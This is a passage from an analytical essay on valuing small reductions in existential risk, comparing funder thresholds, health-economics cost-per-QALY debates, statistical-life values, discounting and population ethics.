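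Sempere proposes three thresholds for such a donor. Sempere gets the lowest, about $5.4 million per basis point, by dividing an estimated $3 billion to $15 billion available for reducing existential risk by a total risk of 7% to 30%. At that price, funders could remove all of the risk with their existing money, so they should be eager to fund anything cheaper. However, the threshold is an average and doesn't show that anyone can buy basis points that cheaply. It also goes out of date as funders get richer. Sempere published the post in July 2026 but describes it as very old work, and its estimate of the available money starts from Open Philanthropy having about $10 billion.

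The second threshold is the cost of reducing risk by funding more technical AI safety researchers. Sempere guesses that the whole AI safety community has cut existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. The community has 300 to 10,000 people, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked in the field for three to seven years on average. Combining these ranges gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. The result depends mostly on the guess about risk reduction, and Sempere admits that the community may have increased the risk by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

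The average cost in this model is $94 billion per basis point, more than 3,000 times the median, because the research achieves almost nothing in a few modelled cases. A funder who wants to do the most expected good should average the risk reduction per dollar instead. On average, $1 million buys a reduction of 0.136 basis points, or about $7.4 million per basis point.

Sempere's highest threshold, about $3 billion per basis point, is based on a hypothetical, much larger Manhattan Project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and eliminates an otherwise certain catastrophe. Sempere concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't strictly limit what a small donor should pay. But Sempere would reject a project that costs more than this threshold, because its approach could not solve the problem even if all of humanity backed it.

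The table applies each figure to the hundredth of a basis point in the running example.

| Figure | Price per basis point | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, lowest threshold | $5.4 million | $54,000 |
| Sempere, safety research (median) | $27 million | $270,000 |
| 2021 question, clearly worth funding | $100 million | $1 million |
| 2021 question, probably not worth funding | $1 billion | $10 million |
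| Sempere, highest threshold | $3 billion | $30 million |
| Saving lives at $5,000 each | $4 billion | $40 million |
| Cotra's conservative estimate | $20 billion | $200 million |

The last three rows do not show what a dollar achieves at a funder that specialises in existential risk. Across the other four, the value still varies by a factor of almost 200, and in the first two rows the project is worth less than it cost. If the retro funder could reduce existential risk elsewhere for $27 million per basis point, an investor who put up the $1 million would lose most of it even though the project succeeded, because the project would be a poor use of money by that funder's standards.

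### When the funder gets richer or finds better grants

If the foundation with $8 million received another $6 million, it would finish paying for C and have $4 million left. If the next-best project produced only 5 units per dollar, the funding bar would fall from 10 to 5 and D's value would double to $4 million. If the foundation instead discovered a large project that produced 15 units per dollar, its bar would rise to 15 and D's value would fall to $1.3 million, even though D would do the same amount of good in every case.

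Coefficient Giving's bar for global health, measured in $CG of good per dollar spent, was about 1,000 in 2022 and early 2023, then rose to about 2,100 as the funder's assets fell and it found better grants. By December 2025, the assets of Good Ventures, its largest donor, had recovered by roughly 50%, but Coefficient Giving lowered the bar only to about 2,000, partly because it kept finding better grants in new areas. In July 2026, it cut the bar back to about 1,000 because it expected far more money in the coming years. It aims to spread its spending over time to fund the best opportunities in each year, so expecting more money later lowers the bar now.

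Coefficient Giving would pay up to $50 for a year of healthy life at a bar of 2,000, and up to $100 at a bar of 1,000. A finished project that had saved 10,000 healthy years was therefore worth $500,000 to Coefficient in December 2025, when the bar was 2,000, and $1 million at the end of July 2026, when it was 1,000. An investor in the project would have doubled the expected payment by waiting those eight months, but could just as easily have lost half of it if the bar had doubled instead. Coefficient warns that much of the future money depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive.

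Bars also differ between funders at any one time. Coefficient estimates that its new bar equals about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell's own bar is 6, down from 8 earlier in the year. A project worth $1 million to Coefficient would be worth $750,000 at GiveWell's bar. With a gap like this, the funders could do more good by moving money from the funder with the lower bar to the one with the higher bar. Such a gap was the main reason Coefficient directed so much of its extra spending to GiveWell's recommendations.

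No large funder appears to have published a similar bar for existential risk, but Coefficient's health bar can be used to update the comparison with saving lives. If the average person alive has 40 healthy years ahead, a basis point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 32 million healthy years. At $100 per healthy year, preventing that loss is worth $3.2 billion, which gives $32 million for the running example. Both figures are twice what the same calculation would have given before July.

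The money available for AI safety has risen even faster than the money for global health. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
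| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Adding the smaller funders brings the totals to roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion. These totals are approximate because some funders give through others and Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks. Far more money may follow, since Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe puts the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, according to the technology news site TNW. If a tenth of that went to existential risk, Sempere's method for the lowest threshold would give $12 million to $53 million per basis point, counting only the new money, and the project in the running example would be worth $120,000 to $530,000.

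More money lowers the funding bar only if funders can spend it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models donations from the new AI fortunes and finds that the field could not absorb the full $6.84 billion a year until 2033. The alternative to paying for a success today is then a grant several years from now. A funder who expects the greatest danger to come before then should put a low value on money it can't spend in time, and so a high dollar value on work that succeeds now. But judging a finished project also takes a grantmaker's time, which the simple formula doesn't include. If staff time is scarcer than money, the funder should subtract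 the good its staff could have done in those hours.

### The same dispute in health economics

Health economists have long argued about whether the price of a healthy year should reflect what the public would pay for it or what a health service gives up to fund it. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a limited budget, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the NHS should buy. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less than one. For about two decades, its standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

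*Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* argues that thresholds like this one seem to come from ideas about what people would pay to improve their own health. The World Health Organization, for example, recommended one to three times a country's income per person, based on estimates of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Economists had produced those estimates to help governments decide how much to spend on health overall. Once a government has fixed the budget, each new treatment displaces another, so the threshold should reflect the health that patients elsewhere lose.

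Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that price at £12,936 per QALY, using spending from around 2008. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) explains their method. The team compared 152 areas of England to estimate how much mortality falls when an area spends more on a type of care. Sicker areas also receive more money, which could make spending look harmful, so the team used each area's social and economic characteristics to isolate the effect of spending. It then converted the years of life saved into QALYs. Only 11 of the 23 types of care had usable data on deaths, so the team had to extrapolate to the others.

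If the estimate is right, the NHS loses about 2.3 QALYs elsewhere for every QALY it buys at £30,000. The loss is much greater with treatments for very rare diseases, where NICE has accepted £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* calculates that each QALY gained at those prices probably displaces between 6 and 60 others.

Zamora and Towse doubt that the evidence is strong enough to justify lowering the threshold. Claxton's team gave an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000, but that probability accounts only for statistical error in the link between spending and deaths. It leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions used to convert deaths into QALYs, such as how long the benefits of a year's spending last and how much the spending improves life for people who would not have died. Zamora and Towse find several plausible sets of assumptions that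 put the figure between £20,000 and £30,000. Later studies that used much the same assumptions as Claxton's team put it between £5,000 and £15,000. The estimates differ by up to a factor of six even with records of deaths from every part of England, and nobody has comparable data for existential risk.

In December 2025, the government and NICE announced an increase in the threshold, and in April 2026 it rose to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2026). A NICE (2025) board paper links the change to a trade deal with the United States and to Britain's industrial strategy, which aim to support drug companies while preserving patients' access to medicines. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of about 70. The increase doesn't settle the economists' dispute. If Claxton's estimate still held, a medicine at the new upper limit would displace 2.7 QALYs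 for each one it provided, unless the government also increased the NHS budget.

A retro funder who pays more than its own funding bar justifies makes the same kind of trade. If its last grants reduce risk by one basis point per $100 million, and it pays $40 million for the project in the running example, it rewards a one-in-a-million reduction with money that could have bought a reduction 40 times as large.

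## The value to everyone now alive

Two funders can value the same project differently because their budgets differ, but the project protects the same people either way. Its social value is the total those people would pay for it. The project in the running example cost $1 million, and its social value is roughly $13 billion if we count only people now alive.

### Adding up what everyone would pay

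With a private good such as bread, each household buys more until another loaf is no longer worth the price. But everyone gets the same amount of a public good, so one more unit benefits them all, and its value is the sum of what each would pay for it. In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson showed that society should keep supplying a public good until this sum equals the cost of one more unit.

Suppose a village of 100 households can buy street lamps at $1,000 each. Each household would pay up to $20 for the first lamp, $12 for a second and $5 for a third, so the lamps are worth $2,000, $1,200 and $500 to the village. The village should buy two, because the third is worth less than its price. No household would buy even one lamp by itself, because the first lamp is worth only $20 to it.

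The households don't have to value the lamp equally. If half of them would pay $24 for the second lamp and the other half nothing, the total is still $1,200. Samuelson's condition determines how many lamps to buy, but the village still has to decide who pays. The condition counts a rich household's dollar the same as a poor one's, unless someone adds distributional weights.

The world should keep paying for small cuts in extinction risk until the next one costs more than everyone together would pay for it. To apply this rule, an economist needs to know how much people would pay for a tiny improvement in their chance of survival.

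### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 risk of death, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate this value. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or they can observe what people already pay for bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags and how much extra they earn for dangerous jobs, such as servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. If two similar jobs differ by a one-in-10,000 annual risk of death and the riskier one pays $1,000 more a year, its workers accept $10 million per statistical life.

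To estimate the value of a statistical life, American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. Both methods have flaws. With wage data, workers may misjudge the danger of their jobs, and those who take dangerous jobs may be the people who mind danger least. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a central figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Two other federal agencies used central figures of about $12 million.

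### The running example

The project lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in a million. Among 340 million Americans, that prevents 340 deaths on average. At a round $10 million per statistical life, the project is worth $3.4 billion to the United States alone, or $10 per American.

People in poorer countries would pay less. Suppose the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, as in the Environmental Protection Agency's carbon estimate. Output per person is about $85,000 in the United States and about $14,000 worldwide, so the average value worldwide would be about $1.6 million. The project prevents 8,000 deaths on average among the world's eight billion people, which makes it worth about $13 billion.

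Distributional weights can raise this total. Under logarithmic utility, every life counts for $10 million in an average American's dollars, and the project is worth $80 billion. In the dollars of someone with the world's average income, the weighted total is still $13 billion. The table also includes the result at Coefficient Giving's $100,000 per healthy year, with an assumed average of 40 healthy years left per person.

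| Who counts, and at what value | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| Americans, $10 million each | $3.4 billion |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | $13 billion |
| Everyone, $100,000 per healthy year | $32 billion |
| Everyone, $10 million each | $80 billion |

Economists usually discount benefits that come later. If the catastrophe would have happened ten years from now, a 3% annual discount rate reduces the $13 billion to about $10 billion, and a 7% rate reduces it to less than $7 billion.

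At $13 billion for a hundredth of a basis point, a full basis point of risk reduction is worth $1.3 trillion to people now alive. A funder who can buy one elsewhere for $100 million should pay no more than that, even though it is 13,000 times less than the value. If the world followed Samuelson's condition, funders would keep paying for safety work until the next basis point cost as much as everyone together would pay for it, and the two figures would be equal. The gap therefore indicates how far the world is from supplying enough safety, provided that funders can buy basis points for roughly $100 million.

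### Jones's spending rule

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a whole society should spend. Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by reducing economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, more than a year's output per person.

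In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period of years. They should increase spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. That leads to a rule:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious guess for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

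This is Samuelson's condition for a country of identical people. Americans consume about $19 trillion a year, and 1.8% of that is about $340 billion. Spending 1% more would cost another $3.4 billion and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9999%, a cut of one in a million. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth the same $3.4 billion to Americans.

The full model lets effectiveness change as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

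| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Some concern for future people | 29.5% |

The last row adds as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the value at stake.

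Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. But it was zero in 33.1% of them, because the risk was so low, or money reduced it so little, that even the first dollar did more good as consumption.

The percentages appear to be too high by the paper's own figures. Jones calculates that removing the whole avoidable half of the risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that half. The model seems to compare ten years of safety spending with the loss of a single year's consumption. The 1.8% has the same problem because the $340 billion is a total. Spread over a decade, it would be only about 0.2% of consumption a year.

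If the model counts ten years of lost consumption, optimal spending falls to zero in the baseline and in most of the simulated runs. With Jones's modest concern for future people, the baseline optimum would be about 2.7% of GDP a year. Without that concern but with a starting risk of 5%, as in the running example, it would be about 8%. AI researchers in a large survey that Jones cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, so a 5% risk is not extreme. There is therefore still a case for very large spending, but a 1% risk is not enough to support it on Jones's other baseline assumptions. Jones told Gilson (2026) that it was impossible to say exactly what the right number is.

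### A cost-benefit case for governments

Governments can tax everyone who benefits, so they can pay for public goods that no private buyer would. Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even under its ordinary cost-benefit rules. They leave the interests of future people out of the argument because they think voters would reject a policy based on those interests.

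A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least five billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a 17% risk per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

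Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, through vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. They judge that the whole programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average.

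At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans alive today. On assumptions they consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

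Samuelson's condition also applies between countries. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would fail a test that counts only the benefits to Americans, which are worth $646 billion, but if a group of countries shared the cost, each could gain more than it paid. A government that ignores the benefits to foreigners undervalues safety, just as a household in the village undervalues a street lamp when it ignores the benefits to its neighbors.

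### Paying to remove the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to eliminate the risk from AI. They assume that AI has taken over all work and the economy grows by 5% to 40% a year. They then find the permanent cut in consumption that would make a future certain to be safe only as good as one that carries a risk of extinction.

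Avoiding a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later is worth at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. The lowest result is about 12%, with economic growth and the discount rate both at 5%. On those assumptions, survival is worth about 235 years of today's consumption, not far above Jones's 180. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore an expected loss of 2.35 years of consumption, and an endless series of payments worth that much would take roughly a tenth of consumption each year. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the value rises to 25% of annual consumption because people have a much richer future to lose.

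The planner counts consumption that continues forever, so these figures include more than the value to people now alive. They also give the value of complete safety, without estimating what any amount of research would achieve. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but that follows only if more money would reduce the risk substantially.

### Very small and very large risks

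The $3.4 billion figure assumes that an average American would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. In the 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, doubted that the usual values of a life hold for tiny risks. He valued a life in a rich country at a few million dollars for ordinary risks, but at $50,000 when the probability of death was below one in a million.

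Parson (2007) reviews the book in *The Big One* and finds none of its arguments for the lower figure persuasive. Posner noted that studies of people's choices don't cover such small risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, because the sums would be a few dollars or less, and that a lack of evidence is no reason to assume a lower value. Posner also argued that people ignore tiny risks. Parson says people tend to overestimate such risks when the danger is unknown, dreaded or out of their control.

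Posner's remaining argument was that, since people demand disproportionately large payments to accept large risks, they might by analogy demand disproportionately small ones to accept tiny risks. But standard models of utility explain the first pattern without predicting the second. In those models, the value of a statistical life is constant for all risks below about one in a thousand, as it is for the person with $1 million in the earlier example.

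Johnson (2009) objects in *The Black Hole Case* that someone who dies in an unlikely accident is just as dead as someone who dies in a likely one. People who neglect tiny risks are making a mistake, which a cost-benefit analysis should not repeat. The Harvard Crimson reported that the philosopher Peter Singer called Posner's argument "bizarre", but the newspaper's reviewer found it intuitive because people at some point stop paying for slightly better seat belts. People can do that without placing a lower value on life. At $10 million per life, a belt that prevents a one-in-10-million risk of death is worth $1, and most people would sensibly refuse to pay $50 for it.

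Posner applied the discount to very unlikely dangers, such as the impact of a huge asteroid. Applying it to small cuts in a 5% risk would make a programme's value depend on how a funder divided it up. A single programme that cut the risk by one in a thousand would be worth about 100 times as much as 2,000 projects that each cut it by one in two million, even though both would save the same number of lives. Even if the project in the running example were valued at only $50,000 per life, it would be worth $400 million, or 400 times its cost.

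Multiplying a fixed value per life by the size of the risk fails for large risks to a country, just as it did for the person with $1 million. At $10 million per life, removing the whole 5% risk would be worth $170 trillion to Americans, almost six times annual US output. The models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner avoid this error because each dollar becomes more valuable to people as they give up more of their consumption.

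### When several catastrophes compete

People who would give up 30% of their income to prevent an AI catastrophe might also give up 30% each to prevent a pandemic, a nuclear war and a climate disaster. They can't pay for all four, which would take 120% of their income. *Averting catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

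One reason is that every payment leaves people with less income, so the next payment hurts more. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) explains that people who have escaped one danger are also more willing to live with other dangers. A country that had ended the threat of catastrophic climate change would therefore pay somewhat less for asteroid defence.

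Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with seven possible catastrophes, using rough guesses for how likely and how harmful each would be. Society would pay to prevent any one of them if it were the only threat, but the best policy is to prevent only five. One of the two it doesn't prevent is climate change, the most damaging of the seven, because they assume it is relatively unlikely. A government therefore has to compare combinations of catastrophes to prevent, rather than start with the worst and work down the list.

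Policies to avert different catastrophes compete for the same income, and the competition is stronger when the catastrophes kill people. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the willingness to pay to avoid major pandemics at 10% or more of annual consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* adds that preventing a major pandemic might crowd out a policy to prevent extreme climate change. An estimate that people would give up a tenth or a quarter of their consumption for AI safety therefore can't be considered on its own, because they would also pay similar amounts from the same income to avert other dangers.

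The effect can also run the other way. Progress against pandemics makes AI safety more valuable, because preventing an AI catastrophe does people little good if a pandemic kills them soon afterwards. Jones suggests accounting for other dangers by discounting the future more heavily. Neither effect matters much for the running example, because a project that costs $1 million and changes the risk by one in a million barely affects people's incomes or the other dangers they face.

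### What the money would achieve

Posner proposed a quick test of whether a government spends enough on a danger. The test divides annual spending by the loss from the catastrophe to find the probability that would justify that spending. By Posner's figures, annual spending on asteroids was about $4 million, and an asteroid two kilometres wide would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion. The spending would be about right if such an impact had a one-in-800-million chance each year. The estimated chance is about one in 250,000, so Posner concluded that more spending was justified.

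Parson points out that this test gives the right amount only if each 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by 1%. If it reduces the risk by half a percent, the right amount is half as large. If nothing can reduce the risk, the right amount is zero, however bad the catastrophe. Jones's rule includes the same effectiveness term, and the guess of 0.01 makes its recommended spending a hundred times smaller than that of Posner's test.

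Nobody has measured this number for AI safety. Jones assumes a wide range of values. Shulman and Thornley defend their minimum of 0.1 percentage points by imagining many worlds that fit the available evidence and claiming that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. With their cautious values for everything else, the programme must lower the risk by about 0.06 points to break even, which is well below their best guess of 0.5 but not far below their minimum.

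The evidence is better for pandemics than for AI catastrophes, which have no similar historical record. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. This argument doesn't depend on the probability of anything unprecedented.

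When costs and benefits are close, small changes in such guesses can reverse the result. Posner included a tiny chance that a particle collider in New York would destroy the Earth, and estimated that the collider would cost society $100 million more than it was worth. Johnson raised the guessed annual benefit from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and calculated a net gain of $1.1 billion.

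The running example leaves far more room for error. If a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $13 billion, a $1 million project needs to lower the risk by only one in 13 billion to be worth its cost. Almost any safety project that helps at all would do that. The greater danger is that a project raises the risk, since by the same calculation an increase of one in a million would do $13 billion of damage.

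## The value to people not yet born

The $13 billion covers only people now alive, but survival would also benefit everyone born afterwards. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, opens with a comparison from Derek Parfit. In 1984, Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second many times worse, though it kills only slightly more people, because it would prevent every later life, whereas survivors of the first could rebuild over several centuries.

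People not yet born are hard to include in a dollar total. They can't bid for safety or answer a survey, and nobody knows how rich they will be. Many will exist only if humanity avoids the catastrophe, so it is unclear whether they would lose anything if it happened.

### What a possible person would pay

If a catastrophe would strike in ten years, children born before then will exist whether or not anyone prevents it, so counting the benefit to them raises no special problem. They receive about $129 billion of the $646 billion benefit in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case. People who would be born after the catastrophe are different, because preventing it determines whether they live.

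An economist can still calculate what these people would pay by treating non-existence as equivalent to death. Suppose a possible person would have the same $1 million and the same preferences as the person in the earlier example. They have a 95% chance of existing and can pay only if they exist. They would give up $4.85 to raise that chance to 95.0001%, as would a living person with a 5% risk of death for the same reduction in risk.

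Unlike a living person, a possible person can't make this choice in advance, because by the time they can decide anything, they already exist and would gain nothing by paying. It is also debatable whether never existing has a utility of zero for someone, since there would be no one for it to be good or bad for.

The answer depends on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so an extra happy life makes the world better. The possible person's $4.85 then counts as much as anyone else's. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but nobody suffers from never being born. The running example would then be worth roughly the $13 billion already calculated, plus something for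 children born before the catastrophe.

Person-affecting views have trouble with choices that change who is born. Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, points out that a person's identity depends on a particular sperm and egg. A climate policy alters how people travel, whom they meet and when they have children, so it eventually changes who exists. If the world keeps polluting, people in 2200 will live in a damaged climate, but most of them would never have been born under a cleaner policy. On a strict person-affecting view, pollution would have harmed none of them. The total view avoids this problem, but it can require large sacrifices to create people. Broome observes that after decades of work philosophers lack even a basic consensus on how to value changes in population.

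### A formula for the whole future

Jones allowed for future people by adding one more generation as large as the present one. Sempere went further in answering the 2021 question about the price of a basis point, with a formula for a population that stays the same size indefinitely:

value of the future = population × yearly value per person ÷ discount rate

The discount rate is the percentage by which each year counts for less than the year before. At 3%, next year counts for 97% as much as this year, and the year after for about 94%. This year and all later years together count for as much as 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33, years at full value.

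If there are 10 billion people and a year of life is worth $10,000 per person, each year of humanity's survival is worth $100 trillion. At a 3% discount rate, the whole future is then worth $3,300 trillion. The project in the running example adds one millionth of this, or $3.3 billion. At a 0.01% discount rate, the same project is worth $1 trillion.

| Discount rate | Worth of the future, in full-value years | Value of the project |
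|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14 | $1.4 billion |
| 3% | 33 | $3.3 billion |
| 1.25% | 80 | $8 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $100 billion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $1 trillion |

The 3% figure is lower than the $13 billion for people now alive, even though it includes them and everyone who comes later. One reason is that it values a year of life at only $10,000. The earlier estimate of $1.6 million per person, spread over 40 remaining years, comes to $40,000 a year, which would multiply every figure in the last column by four. The other reason is that a 3% rate gives the distant future almost no weight. About 95% of the total comes from the next hundred years, compared with about 1% at a 0.01% rate.

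Another participant in the 2021 discussion objected that a constant population is unrealistic and that small changes in the rate greatly change the result. Sempere replied that assuming a constant population was more likely to understate the future's value than to overstate it. That is true if the population grows, but not if it shrinks.

### Why count later years for less?

The choice of discount rate changes the answer by a factor of several hundred, so the reasons for discounting matter. One is impatience, which economists call pure time preference. A person might prefer a good dinner tonight to the same dinner next year. But many philosophers find it hard to see why a benefit to somebody else should matter less merely because it comes later. At a 3% discount rate, a life in 200 years would count for about 1/440 of a life today.

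People may also be richer in future. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in a century will be about seven times richer, and under logarithmic utility an extra dollar will benefit them one-seventh as much. This is a good reason to discount their dollars but not their lives, because they would also pay about seven times as many dollars for the same gain in safety, and the two effects cancel. Sempere's $10,000 is already in today's dollars, so discounting it for growth would count future people for less because they are richer.

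A third reason to discount later benefits is that humanity may end anyway before they arrive. Even someone who cares equally about all generations should discount for this. But the risk would have to be very high to justify the usual rates. A 3% chance of extinction every year would give humanity only a 5% chance of lasting a century. A risk of about 1% per century would justify a discount rate of only 0.01% a year.

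Governments mostly discount future benefits for other reasons. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies base their discount rates on impatience and on opportunity cost, the return that money could earn elsewhere. Opportunity cost matters for deciding when to spend, since $1 million invested at 3% would grow to about $19 million in a century. But the return available elsewhere doesn't make a later life less valuable.

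Some economists take the discount rate directly from financial markets. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, compare William Nordhaus's risk-free interest rate of about 6% with the 1.25% discount rate used in Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. The running example would be worth $1.7 billion at Nordhaus's rate and $8 billion at Stern's. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, objects that future generations don't take part in today's markets. Interest rates therefore reflect the preferences of only some of the people affected.

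### If the danger never goes away

Anyone who discounts only for the chance of extinction has to estimate that chance. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) extends a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. In this model, a cut of a given size is worth less when the risk is higher, although people who think the risk is high usually conclude that reducing it is especially valuable.

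Suppose existential risk is 5% in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect 20 centuries, counting this one. A century is worth $10,000 trillion at Sempere's values, so a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk is worth $200 billion. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only five centuries, and the same cut is worth $50 billion.

Removing all of this century's risk would be worth exactly one century whether the risk is 5% or 20% per century, because 5% of 20 centuries and 20% of five centuries are both one century. Humanity would face the same danger again in the next century, so removing the risk now would not secure the long future that people hope to protect.

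Growth can raise these figures considerably. If the second century is worth twice the first, the third three times the first, and so on, the $200 billion becomes $4 trillion. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, it becomes $156 trillion. At a 20% risk, the corresponding figures are only $250 billion and $2.25 trillion, because humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy much growth. *High risk, low reward* also warns that demographers expect the population to shrink, and that even expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference.

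### A dangerous period that ends

The main reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between inventing the means to destroy themselves and learning to control it. If humanity is in such a period, surviving this century could secure a very long future.

Thorstad's model can represent this with a risk of r per century for N centuries, followed by a lower risk of s per century. The value of a small cut in this century's risk is then:

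size of cut × value of a century × [(1 − (1 − r)^N) ÷ r + (1 − r)^(N−1) × (1 − s) ÷ s]

The first term in the square brackets is the number of dangerous centuries humanity can expect to live through if it survives this one. The second is the expected number of safe centuries, which depends on surviving the rest of the dangerous period. The table applies the formula to the running example, with a later risk of 0.01% per century.

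| Length of dangerous period | Project's value if the risk is 5% per century | Project's value if the risk is 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | $100 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 2 centuries | $95 trillion | $80 trillion |
| 10 centuries | $63 trillion | $13 trillion |
| 50 centuries | $8.3 trillion | $52 billion |

*High risk, low reward* explains the bottom row with an analogy. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should try hard to survive it, since a long life may follow. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do this weekend, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

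Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon enough or fall far enough. Humanity might reduce it by becoming wiser, for example by uniting politically, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many citizens to protect as they do. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at about one in 10,000 and the total existential risk at one in six. Most of the danger comes from technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI, which a few colonists on Mars might not escape.

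The strongest argument Thorstad considers comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more of their income on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, when most of the risk comes from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

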